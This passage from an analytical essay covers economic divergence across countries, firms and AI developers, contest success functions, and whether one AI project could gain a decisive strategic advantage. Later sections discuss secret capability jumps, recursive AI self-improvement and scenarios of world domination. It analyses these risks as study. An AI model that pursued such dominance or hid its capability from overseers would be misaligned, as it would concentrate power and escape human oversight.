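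The fixed-lag formula from the previous section explains part of this result. If followers stay 42.5 years behind and the frontier's growth rises by 1.8 percentage points, the ratio between them eventually grows by a factor of exp(0.018 × 42.5), or about 2.1. Comin and Mestieri get the same factor by 2000 when they keep lags and intensities at their initial levels. The industrial revolution would therefore have roughly doubled the ratio even if followers had not become worse at adopting technology.

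In the model, long adoption lags account for about half of the income divergence in the 19th century. The lags shrank in the 20th century, which by itself would have brought incomes closer together. If the intensity of adoption had stayed at its pre-industrial level, the ratio of Western to non-Western income would have been almost the same in 2000 as in 1820. If intensity had diverged as it did but the lags had not shrunk, the ratio would have risen 3.5-fold.

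A short lag is therefore not enough for a follower to keep up. This supports Rasmus Andersen's objection to the fixed-lag model of growth after AI, which is that poor countries often fail to complete the path that frontier countries took. It also means the date a country first gets a technology can be a poor guide to how much capability it gains.

Comin and Mestieri do not establish why intensity diverged. They checked whether newer technologies need more capital or produce goods that are harder to trade, and neither explanation looked promising. Geography and institutions also seem unlikely explanations, because geography has not changed and the quality of institutions has become more similar across countries. Their simulation cannot show whether the ratio would grow forever, because they assume that all countries eventually grow at the same rate.

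### The upper tail of firm sizes

Firms differ from countries in that their sizes do have an approximately Pareto tail. One can estimate its exponent from two points. About 11.4% of American firms have at least 20 employees and about 0.4% have at least 500. The fraction of firms falls by a factor of 28.5 while size rises by a factor of 25, so the tail exponent is

ζ = ln 28.5 / ln 25 ≈ 1.04

*Economic Growth and the Rise of Large Firms* (Chen, 2026) uses this method and a more precise one that includes all the size classes in the tail. Neither method tests whether the tail is Pareto, because a straight line fits any two points and the second method assumes a Pareto shape.

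Chen finds that the tail becomes heavier as countries grow richer. In 33 OECD countries between 2008 and 2017, a doubling of income per head was associated with an exponent about 0.04 to 0.05 lower. Among more than 130 countries, richer ones also tend to have heavier tails. In the United States, the fitted exponent fell from about 1.11 in 1978 to 1.05 in 2019, and tax data suggest that the trend may go back a century. The trend also appears within both manufacturing and services, so the shift of workers from one to the other does not explain it.

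Chen explains the trend with a model in which firms learn only from firms that are more productive than they are. Let S(z) be the fraction of firms with productivity above z, and let η (eta) be the yearly rate at which each firm meets a better one. A firm at productivity x that has such a meeting ends up above z with probability S(z)/S(x). This is small for firms far below z and close to 1 for firms just below it. Adding up all the firms below z, the fraction above z grows at the rate

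η·ln(1/S(z))

In a Pareto distribution with exponent ζ, the fraction of firms above a level z, S(z), satisfies ln(1/S(z)) = ζ·ln z, so this fraction grows faster the higher z is. The tail remains Pareto, but its exponent falls at the rate η. In Luttmer's model, where firms meet others at random, the exponent stays constant.

Every firm in Chen's model has the same expected growth rate, so Gibrat's law holds. The tail becomes heavier without lasting differences in firms' growth rates and without accelerating growth. The best firms improve as quickly as the others because they keep finding better firms to learn from. This again requires a distribution with no upper limit. Chen cites survey evidence that firms rarely leap from old technology to the frontier and that large firms are more likely to adopt frontier technology.

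The model predicts that average output is proportional to ζ/(ζ − 1), where ζ is the exponent, and that ζ − 1 shrinks by a constant percentage each year. Both predictions fit the American data well. When the exponent falls from 1.11 to 1.05, predicted output roughly doubles, which is close to the actual growth in output per head. But predicted and actual output both rise fairly steadily over the 41 years, and two such series are usually highly correlated whether or not one causes the other.

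The estimation method may also favour the model, because the method cannot produce an exponent below 1, the limit that the model predicts. Chen reports similar correlations with methods that lack this restriction. He also cites work by Cao and colleagues on the largest 1% of American firms, whose exponent fell from 1.17 in 1995 to 0.99 in 2014. If the exponent kept falling below 1, it would contradict the model.

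The exponential map could also produce a falling exponent, because the exponent is proportional to 1/t when growth rates are exponentially distributed. The fall from 1.11 to 1.05 would then mean that firms had already been growing apart for about 750 years by 1978, which is absurd. The faster fall that Cao and colleagues found would imply only about 100 years by 1995. The estimates are too uncertain to rule out the map, but it still describes firms poorly because they constantly enter and exit the market.

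### Why leading firms have pulled ahead

The gap between firms has widened in productivity as well as size. In work for the OECD, Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal found that the world's most productive firms had become more productive relative to other firms in the same industries since the early 2000s. This does not show that the same firms stay ahead, because the gap can widen even if the firms at the top keep changing.

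*A Tale of Sunset Industries* (Yao, 2023) explains that Akcigit and Ates attribute the rise in concentration since about 1980 to weaker diffusion. When followers learn less from leaders, markets become more concentrated and growth slows. In the earlier models, weaker diffusion corresponds to a fall in the mixing rate q.

Yao raises two difficulties with this explanation. First, weaker diffusion also protects leaders from imitation, which encourages them to innovate. In Akcigit and Ates's own calibration, the two effects nearly cancel, so growth falls little. Second, concentration in the United States has risen for about a hundred years, and a change that began around 1980 cannot explain the earlier rise.

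Yao proposes instead that research has become harder. American research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has fallen, so by his measure each unit of research achieves about a nineteenth as much. Harder research slows followers more than leaders, because followers can catch up only by learning and inventing, while leaders also benefit from already being ahead. The tail therefore becomes heavier. In a version of the model fitted to American data, a roughly sevenfold fall in research productivity from 1980 to 2020 accounts for most of the changes in growth and concentration.

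This explanation has a problem with dates too. Yao notes that productivity growth rose from the 1900s to the 1930s, but the record of rising concentration begins in 1918, so slower growth can hardly have caused the first part of that rise. His evidence from American industries since 1987 is also a correlation. Industries with less productivity growth per dollar of research are more concentrated, which could equally mean that concentration makes research less productive.

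Chen and Yao thus explain the same heavier tail in nearly opposite ways, Chen as the way the economy grows and Yao as a consequence of growth slowing down. Chen finds that the tail gets heavier as OECD countries become richer, but this is consistent with both explanations, because research may also get harder as a country becomes richer. Measuring how quickly followers copy particular technologies would test more directly whether diffusion has weakened.

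Lasting differences do not always produce a heavy tail. In *The distribution of technological progress*, Carnabuci (2012) counted American patents from 1975 to 1999 in more than 400 fields of technology. The field sizes follow an exponential distribution, whose tail is thinner than that of a lognormal or Pareto distribution. Fields that were larger on average also grew faster on average, but each field's own growth slowed as it became larger. Carnabuci concludes that fields tend towards different sizes instead of diverging for ever. Groups with unequal growth rates behave in much the same way when they mix. But his test has only four growth periods for each field, and this kind of regression tends to find a slowdown over so few periods even where Gibrat's law holds.

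## Evidence from AI developers

Countries' incomes grow by a few per cent a year, so the ratios between them take decades to change much. The inputs of AI developers, the companies that train the most advanced AI models, grow far faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the total stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Differences between developers could therefore emerge within a few years. The evidence is mainly about which developer leads, how far behind the others are, and what resources each has.

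### How long a leader stays ahead

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from over 50 benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the top position and held it for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 held it longest, for 98 days.

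This turnover exaggerates how often one company overtakes another. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until o1, also from OpenAI, replaced it, so the company led for 194 days in a row. Epoch AI also counts every increase in the top score as a change of leader, even when it is within the margin of error. And two equally good developers would take turns at the top just because they release models on different dates.

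The lead has nevertheless moved between companies. Anthropic took it from OpenAI in February 2024, and OpenAI took it back that September. In early September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), which publishes a different index, ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Meta third. If one developer had a large and lasting growth advantage, such changes should be rare.

The United States has produced every frontier AI model since 2023, according to Epoch AI data that runs to about the end of 2025. Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14.

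### How far behind the followers are

Many developers behind the frontier release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The leading models are closed, so only their developers have the parameters. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of three months, or about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, since January 2023. For January to May 2026, it found an average lag of four months and 8 points. This is only weak evidence that the gap is widening, because the 90% confidence interval for the later estimate, 7 to 11 points, includes the earlier estimate of about 7.

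The method also tends to produce short lags. An open model counts as having caught up with an older leader unless the leader is significantly better, so noisy scores favour the open model. If the open model must score higher than the leader, the lag is six months. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers optimise more heavily for public ones. Developers of closed models don't always release their best work, so the index doesn't always include it.

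The choice of benchmarks can change the result considerably. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested. On the benchmarks DeepSeek itself reported, V4 Pro was about level with American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own set, which includes non-public tests, it was about eight months behind.

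Open models lag behind closed ones by a similar amount on cyberattack tasks. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models on its own tests in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier, and on simulated attacks on whole networks it matched those released just under seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

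The lag does not narrow further in later estimates, although these come from different tests. Epoch AI's summary page *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks in October 2026. It gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly in September.

Each of these lags measures how long ago the frontier was at the follower's present level. When the frontier jumps, the ratio between the two widens at once, but the lag grows by only one day per day until the follower makes the same jump. Two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, produced some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had observed. AISI warned that the shorter lag did not predict whether open models would repeat these jumps. In joint tests by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), Kimi K3, a July 2026 model from the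 Chinese company Moonshot, performed significantly below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks.

The same thing happens with general scores. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a June 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis index. GLM-5.2 scored 51, the same as a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model already scored 60.

### From lags to ratios

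Converting a lag into a ratio requires knowing how fast the frontier moves. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated in December 2025 that the length of cyber tasks a model can complete unassisted, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling about every eight months. Progress has since sped up, and in May 2026 AISI estimated that a related measure was doubling about every four months. The table applies the fixed-lag formula to both doubling times.

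| Lag | Leader's task length relative to the follower's, doubling every 8 months | The same, doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 7 months | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| 10 months | 2.4 | 5.7 |

The lag can therefore shrink while the ratio of task lengths grows. With the 2025 lag of 6 to 10 months and a doubling time of eight months, the leaders could complete tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as the best open models could. With the 2026 lag of 4 to 7 months and a doubling time of four months, the ratio is 2.0 to 3.4. These figures are rough because the two doubling times are for different tasks. The ratio shrinks only if the lag falls by a larger percentage than the doubling time.

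On CAISI's scale, an extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are 3^2.3, or about 12.5, times as high. This gap raises the success rate much more on hard tasks than on easy ones. If V4 Pro solves a certain kind of task 10% of the time, the formula predicts that GPT-5.5 solves it 58% of the time. If V4 Pro succeeds 90% of the time, the formula predicts that GPT-5.5 succeeds 99% of the time.

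### Computing power, spending and revenue

Developers' resources differ much more than their models' scores do. The table lists one model from each of seven developers, with Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate of the number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

| Developer | Country | Model | Release | Training operations (10^24) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | United States | Grok 4 | July 2025 | 500 | 147.4 |
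| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5 | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 33 | 142.0 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 15 | 144.9 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148.2 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | 4.4 | 144.6 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146.5 |

The training compute estimates for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max are speculative, and the newest frontier models have no published estimates. If the available estimates are right, the largest training run used 119 times as much computing power as the smallest, and the three American models account for 95% of the total. The log spread in computing power is about 1.6, compared with 1.06 for countries' incomes per head in 1990. But all the models' scores are within 8 points of each other, and Grok 4 is only 1 point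 ahead of DeepSeek-V3.2.

The ECI has no true zero, so its log spread would be meaningless, but its points can be converted into time. If 8 points correspond to a lag of about four months, 1 point corresponds to about two weeks. Grok 4's hundredfold advantage in training computation therefore gave it very little lead over DeepSeek-V3.2, whether measured in points or time.

DeepSeek-V3.2 came out five months later, which explains part of the difference. Estimates cited by Cunningham and colleagues suggest that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 10 each year. Over five months, the reduction is a factor of 1.5 to 2.5, which leaves a factor of about 50 to 80 to explain. Errors in the estimates or training aimed at public benchmarks may account for some of this. Copying probably matters too, because techniques, unlike chips, spread between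 developers.

The size of one training run is also a poor measure of a developer's resources. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development computing power for final training runs in 2024, and the rest for experiments. Developers also need chips to run their models. A developer with ten times as many chips can run about ten times as many copies of an equally good model, but benchmark scores don't reflect the number of copies.

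Spending is also concentrated in a few companies. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google's owner Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending that year. Some of this pays for data centres that other developers rent, so a developer's own spending can understate the computing power available to it.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at more than $65 billion by August 2026. Press reports put OpenAI's at over $40 billion in August and, citing unnamed sources, near $70 billion in late September, so the two companies are within a factor of two. Cloutier and colleagues think that the open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can now do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth, whereas nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025. If they are right, the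 diffusion that narrows gaps in scores could also start to spread revenue more widely or lower the price of these tasks.

### The power law among supercomputers

Seven training runs are too few to show the shape of a distribution's tail, but the list of the world's top 500 supercomputers is long enough. Hilbert (2014), in *Scale-free power-laws as interaction between progress and diffusion*, found that the performance of these computers follows a power law. He rejected several standard explanations, including preferential attachment, in which whatever is already large attracts more growth. His data suggest that the power law comes from exponential progress and exponential diffusion together. The newest technology is the most powerful but few have it, while older technology is weaker and more common.

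A simplified version shows how this can work. Suppose that performance at the frontier grows at the rate g, so technology of age a is weaker by a factor of exp(−ga). Suppose also that the number of machines with technology of age a is proportional to exp(λa), where λ (lambda) is the rate of diffusion. A machine exceeds performance y if its technology is younger than ln(F/y)/g, where F is the frontier. The number of such machines is then roughly proportional to

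exp(λ·ln(F/y)/g) = (F/y)^(λ/g)

This is a power law with tail exponent λ/g. If performance and the number of machines both double every year, the exponent is 1. Faster progress makes the tail heavier, and faster diffusion makes it thinner, as in the earlier models of copying and of unequal ages.

Hilbert's explanation does not require lasting differences between supercomputer owners or growth that speeds up with size, so a heavy-tailed distribution of computing power is not evidence that the leaders are pulling away from the rest. But his data predate the current spending on AI, and a few companies that reinvest their revenue in chips may well produce a different pattern.

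### How techniques spread between developers

Followers can learn from published methods, open weights and a rival model's outputs. Publication can help them catch up sooner even when it omits the details, as Davidson argued about OpenAI's announcement of o1. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after that announcement, and Epoch AI describes it as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

Releasing the weights goes further, because the recipient gets the finished model and needs only enough chips to run it. According to AISI, an attempt at a long simulated cyberattack using 100 million tokens (pieces of text) costs about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which are both open models. The open models did not get as far in the attack. Once weights are public, the developer cannot withdraw them, and users can remove the safeguards.

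Distillation, or training on a rival model's outputs, lets a trailing developer copy some of a closed model's abilities without seeing its weights. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so far behind on cyber exploits, plausibly because closed models often refuse to write exploits and so provide few examples to copy. If so, distillation would narrow the gap on ordinary tasks but leave it wide on the tasks that matter most for security.

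American controls on chip exports instead restrict an input that followers cannot download. The Chinese training runs in the table were much smaller than the others. The controls may have contributed to this, but the Chinese developers may also have had less money or preferred cheaper methods. If the controls are meant to keep Chinese models far behind, a lag of seven or eight months is a modest result.

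A developer can also withhold a model or restrict access to it, which keeps rivals from training on its outputs. In June 2026, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued that progress in open models made the debate about such restrictions pointless. The results for Kimi K3 a month later suggest that this was premature. If open models keep trailing closed ones by as much as they have recently, restricting a model probably delays wide access to similar capabilities by around half a year. That may be enough time to repair some vulnerable software, but it does not stop the capabilities from spreading. Government oversight is also limited, because the White House's voluntary reviews cover certain closed frontier models but reportedly not open ones (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

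### Whether AI research feeds itself

A developer's lead could grow faster than its advances spread to rivals if better models sped up its research. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind this figure. It also reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

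These two findings are compatible. Even if the 26% of the work that Claude led had taken no time and the rest had gone at the old speed, the work overall would have been only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The absence of a doubling is therefore weak evidence against feedback.

Cunningham and colleagues ask when feedback would be strong enough to keep accelerating progress without any more researchers or chips. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when half the computing power is enough to train an equally capable model. Suppose that a 1% rise in A directly changes the speed of further improvement by a%, because earlier discoveries make later ones easier or harder. Suppose it also makes models b% more capable, and that each 1% of capability speeds up improvement by c%. Growth then accelerates by itself if

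a + bc > 1

The left side corresponds to φ in the equation X′ = gX^φ. Past studies of software and other technologies find that a alone is below 1, so the outcome depends on how much AI helps.

They estimate that the condition is met if one more ECI point raises research productivity by at least 15%. Reports of how much AI speeds up engineers imply a gain of about 9% per point since the arrival of coding agents, AI systems that write and test software on their own. The feedback is therefore about 60% as strong as the condition requires, and it appears to be strengthening. In a simulation from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026), full automation of software research with 5% automation elsewhere produces a singularity within six years.

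Feedback below the threshold can still widen the gaps between developers. At 60% strength, an initial advantage, measured in logarithms, produces a further advantage 0.6 times as large, which produces another 0.36 times as large as the original, and so on. The total is 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times the original advantage. If better staff and more chips would by themselves give a developer a lasting 20% lead in algorithmic efficiency, feedback would eventually raise that lead to 58%, since 1.2^2.5 is about 1.58. At 90% strength, the leader would eventually be more than six times as efficient. These figures assume that developers share nothing, and diffusion would reduce them.

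In a second loop, a developer with a better model earns more, buys more chips and trains an even better model. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening in individual companies. They leave this loop out of their estimate of 9% against 15%, partly because they expect it to be slower. The loop resembles the reinvestment in hardware that could make a lead grow in the RAND model. Investors weaken it when they pay for a follower's chips before the follower has the revenue to buy them.

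Other inputs may limit the feedback. If training involves two equally expensive steps and AI makes only one of them ten times as efficient, total cost falls from 100 to 55, and no further improvement in that step can bring it below 50. Progress then speeds up only temporarily. AI might also become much better at research on algorithms but only slightly better at other work. A developer's lead on research benchmarks would then overstate its lead in the wider economy.

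The pace of progress alone cannot show whether AI research has crossed the threshold for self-amplification. In the model of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), research can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible. Fast growth in chips and staff can also produce rapid progress without self-amplification.

Two members of Cunningham's team, writing for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), call their calibration "very loose" and do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The main obstacle is missing data. Developers have not published how much computing power their AI systems use for research, and estimates of how fast overall algorithmic efficiency grows range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year. The continuous growth rates at the two ends of this range differ by a factor of 1.8. The strength of the feedback is proportional to this growth rate, all else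 equal, so this uncertainty alone is larger than the shortfall between 9% and 15%.

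## How capability becomes power

The largest training run in the previous section used over a hundred times as much computation as the smallest, but the two models scored almost the same. How much power such an advantage brings depends on what happens when groups compete for something they cannot all have. Economists describe this competition with contest success functions, which turn the resources each side commits into its chance of winning or its share of the prize. *Economics of Conflict*, an overview of the field, compares them to the production functions that turn inputs into output. Contest success functions matter even when nobody fights, because groups can use their arms to deter others and to bargain.

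### Two contest functions

In the ratio form, which the economist Gordon Tullock introduced, the chance that group i wins is

p_i = Y_i^d / ΣY_j^d

Here the exponent d measures how decisive superior capability is. A group with twice its rival's capability wins 67% of the time if d is 1, 80% if d is 2 and 89% if d is 3. As d increases, the stronger group's chance of winning approaches 100%.

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, set out an alternative that depends on differences instead of ratios:

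p_i = exp(κY_i) / Σexp(κY_j)

The constant κ (kappa) measures how much each extra unit of capability counts. In both formulas, Y is strictly the capability a group commits to the contest, so using its total capability for Y assumes that every group commits the same fraction.

Both functions can make power more unequally distributed than capability. The ratio form does so if d is above 1, and the difference form does if κ is large enough. For groups with capabilities of 1 and 2, κ has to exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. If κ is 0.5, the stronger group has 62% of the power, less than its 67% share of capability.

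To see what the ratio form does to the upper tail, suppose capability has a Pareto tail with exponent ζ, and call Y^d a group's weight in the contest. The weight exceeds w when Y exceeds w^(1/d), so

P(weight exceeds w) ∝ (w^(1/d))^(−ζ) = w^(−ζ/d)

The tail exponent of power is therefore ζ/d. If ζ is 3, the top 1% of a large population have 5% of all capability. If d is 2, the tail exponent of power is 1.5, and the same 1% have 22% of all power. The spread of log power is d times the spread of log capability.

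The difference form uses the weight exp(κY), which has the same form as exp(tx), with capability Y in place of the growth rate x and κ in place of time t. An exponential distribution of capability with an average of 1/b therefore becomes a Pareto distribution of power with exponent b/κ. If capability has a Pareto tail, the tail of power is heavier than that of any Pareto distribution, and in a large population the strongest group has almost all of the power.

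Whether a growing absolute gap matters also depends on which of the two functions applies. The table uses the groups that start at 1 and 2 and both grow at 3% a year.

| Year | Absolute gap | Ratio | Stronger group's chance, ratio form (d = 2) | Stronger group's chance, difference form (κ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 80% | 73% |
| 50 | 4.4 | 2 | 80% | 99% |
| 100 | 19.2 | 2 | 80% | almost 100% |

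Under the difference form, Sandberg's rule that absolute gaps grow implies that the stronger group's power grows too. But this requires κ to stay fixed for a century, which is hard to believe. An extra thousand soldiers would have to matter as much between armies of a million as between armies of two thousand. If κ instead falls in inverse proportion to average capability, power again depends only on the ratio of the groups' capabilities.

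The two functions are the same if one measures capability on a logarithmic scale, because exp(κ·ln Y) equals Y^κ. Chess ratings work this way, so a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about 90% of the time, whatever their ratings.

Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to suit battles on uniform ground between fully informed opponents whose weapons never lose effectiveness. He thought the difference form fitted better where the losers have refuges, information is poor and the winner gets tired or distracted. He also objected that the ratio form rules out peace, because if neither side commits anything, each has half the prize and either could take all of it with the smallest effort. The ratio form also rules out surrender, because a side that commits nothing while the other fights loses everything.

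In one of Hirshleifer's examples of the difference form, one player values a prize at 400, the other values it at 100, and κ is 0.04. The first player commits about 66 units, and the second commits nothing but still keeps 6.7% of the prize. A weaker group may therefore do better by giving in than by fighting, because even a victor needs a lot of effort to find and seize everything.

### The effect of a coalition

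Suppose a leader with a capability of 3 faces ten groups with a capability of 1 each, and the exponent d is 2. If all eleven compete separately, the leader's chance of winning is 9/(9 + 10), or 47%, although it has only 23% of total capability. If the ten groups pool their capability, the leader's chance falls to 9/(9 + 100), or 8%.

| Groups that pool their capability | Leader's chance |
|---|---|
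| None | 47% |
| 3 | 36% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 8% |

The exponent d, which makes superior capability decisive, also makes alliances valuable. If d were 1, the leader's chance would be 23% whether or not the others formed an alliance.

Real allies lose some capability to poor coordination. If the ten could use only half of their combined capability, the leader's chance of winning would be 26%, and if they lost more than about two thirds of it, they would do better separately. Each member also has a reason to contribute less and rely on the others. The leader can recruit allies too, and with three of the ten on its side, it would have 6 units against 7 and a 42% chance of winning.

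A leader with more than half of all capability has a better than even chance of beating everybody else combined, whatever the value of d. In the earlier calculation for ten groups with permanently different growth rates, the leader passed half after about 170 years. Until a leader passes half, its power depends on whether the others can cooperate.

### An unbroken range of players

Sandberg made a similar argument in 1998. He wrote that if players range continuously from strongest to weakest, no single player can easily control the system, because others of similar strength and many weaker ones could ally against it. The danger comes when one group becomes much stronger than the rest.

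The contest function supports this. If the leader stays at 3 and the other ten groups still total 10, but are spread out at 2.5, 2, 1.5, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the leader's chance falls from 47% to 37% when everybody competes separately. More importantly, the two groups just below the leader now have 4.5 units together, which is enough to outmatch it. When all ten are at 1, it takes four of them. An alliance of two is presumably easier to form and hold together than an alliance of four.

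But a range of players that prevents domination may not prevent war. Balance-of-power theory predicts that parity promotes peace, according to the online text *The Balance of Power and War*. Power transition theory holds instead that a rising country dissatisfied with the order the dominant country has shaped may go to war to change it. Fisunoglu, Kang and colleagues note in *Assessing the Power of Nations* (2021) that scholars still disagree about which theory is right. Sandberg's claim is therefore much better supported as a claim about domination than about peace.

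### Secret jumps and openness

Sandberg expected the other players to watch closely for any attempt to pull ahead. Secretly planned jumps would therefore be especially destabilising, because a player might become dominant before anyone could react. In the example, if the leader secretly quadrupled its capability from 3 to 12, its chance of beating all ten others combined would rise from 8% to 59%.

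Secrecy matters more when growth is fast. If capability grows 3% a year, a group that hides a year of progress is 3% stronger than its rivals believe, and with d at 2 the odds in its favour are about 6% better than they appear. If capability grows tenfold a year, the group is ten times as strong as its rivals believe, and with the same d its odds are a hundred times better than they appear.

Sandberg thought that the leading players should therefore demand openness from each other. Nobody wants to be at another's mercy, so he expected mutual openness to benefit all of them. This is doubtful for a group that expects to jump ahead, because it would give up a chance of dominance by agreeing to openness. That group's agreement also matters most. Sandberg mentioned that espionage might become good enough to force openness on everyone, even without the leader's consent.

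What groups disclose also matters. In a paper on openness in AI development, Bostrom finds that openness about safety measures and goals is plausibly good for both present and future generations, but that openness about source code, science and possibly capability could tighten the competition at a critical time. Sandberg's argument requires only that rivals can see each other's capability, not that they can copy the technology behind it. But if Bostrom is right, even visible capability could do harm, for example because groups may hurry when they see that the race is close.

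### Weak groups that can do great harm

Sandberg also considered a case in which the have-nots can seriously hurt the haves, for example through terrorism. A group can cause a disaster without any chance of winning if its capability exceeds some fixed threshold, so a contest function does not describe this case well.

Suppose a weapon of mass destruction requires a capability of 10, and two groups start at 1 and 2 and each grow at 3% a year. The stronger group reaches 10 after 54 years and the weaker after 78. The stronger group is always twice as capable, but from year 78 each can devastate the other. If ten groups have the weapon and each has a 1% chance of using it in any year, the chance that at least one does is nearly 10% a year. Sandberg concluded that the situation becomes less stable as technology advances, and that goodwill towards the have-nots reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate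 it.

Sandberg saw one exception, a standoff like the Cold War, but it would require a few groups to control the technology strictly. Otherwise the leaders could speed ahead until nobody can hurt them, try to control the situation, or neutralise the have-nots. If they neutralised the have-nots, the leaders would lose the useful ideas those groups produce and frighten the groups just below the top, who might expect to be next. Sandberg considered only speeding ahead completely stable, but earlier in the same post he had doubted that anybody could know in advance which level of technology would be safe, especially while the others keep learning from the leaders.

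The case also depends on Sandberg's premise that defences do not keep pace with weapons. If they did, the threshold would rise with the frontier, and the ability to do harm would again depend on relative capability. He did not argue for the premise in detail, and thought it worth asking what circumstances might change it.

### Decisive strategic advantage

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for technological and other advantages great enough to let one actor achieve complete world domination. He thought a project might gain such an advantage by developing superintelligent AI some months before anyone else. As *counter considerations on ai arms races* points out, the premise that AI could give a superpower this advantage at all needs separate support.

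Many people who expect AI to improve gradually think no project will get that far ahead. Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that a slow transition is more likely to end with many powerful actors, because developers would license their systems widely and competitors would have time to catch up. They think this would probably keep the balance of power closer to the existing one in the short term.

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that gradual progress could still produce a decisive advantage. He claimed that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could probably have defeated the whole world of 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then. Leads of that size are common in technology. As in his exchange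 with Davidson, he expected spying to speed up less than research, so a leading project could keep its discoveries secret while using those that others published. He thought there was a more than 30% chance that a single project could gain a decisive advantage even if progress is gradual.

Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* cites the 1991 Gulf War as an example of what a technological lead of 20 to 30 years can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had time to dig in. The American-led coalition barely matched it in numbers but destroyed it in about 100 hours.

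Growth in output cannot explain such results. Thirty years of 3% annual growth multiplies output by 2.4. A country with a quarter of world output would then produce only about 60% of what the whole world produced 30 years earlier, so no value of d would give it an even chance against that earlier world. Kokotajlo's claim holds only if the quality of weapons counts for much more than the quantity of output, as it did in the Gulf.

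Several people challenged his historical evidence. One pointed out that a Germany of 1939 sent back to 1910 would soon run out of fuel, because the industry of 1910 could not supply it. Kokotajlo thought Germany would conquer western Europe before that happened. The same critic noted that the United States invaded Afghanistan with a lead he thought was close to 30 years and still suffered a political defeat. This is possible under Dahl's definition of power, because destroying an army does not by itself get people to do what one wants.

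Another objection was that the figure of 30 years comes from countries that already had a large part of the world's resources, whereas a project that spends a billion dollars a year is about 17 doublings smaller than the world economy. Kokotajlo replied that Hernán Cortés had less than a hundred-thousandth of the region's income when he landed in Mexico, and ruled it three years later. But local enemies of the Aztecs helped Cortés a great deal, so his success is also an example of a coalition.

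Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that it would be self-defeating for a company to hoard its technology. A project needs chips, capital and other firms' private technology, and it pays for them by selling its own technology. In a fast-growing economy, a project that sold nothing would soon be poor compared with its rivals. Christiano agreed that a major country could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a table on a personal wiki, records that Kokotajlo and Christiano still differ on whether one project could get massively ahead without a sudden jump in AI. Kokotajlo expects that it could.

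A few months later, Kokotajlo found a mistake in his argument. He had confused a lead measured in discoveries with a lead measured in time. Suppose a project is 300 discoveries ahead and its rivals make 100 a year, so it leads by 3 years. If research everywhere becomes ten times as fast, the rivals can make those 300 discoveries in 0.3 years. If a decisive lead was 30 years at the old pace, it is 3 years at the new pace, but either way it is 3,000 discoveries. The project therefore still has to increase its lead tenfold, which the faster pace alone doesn't achieve.

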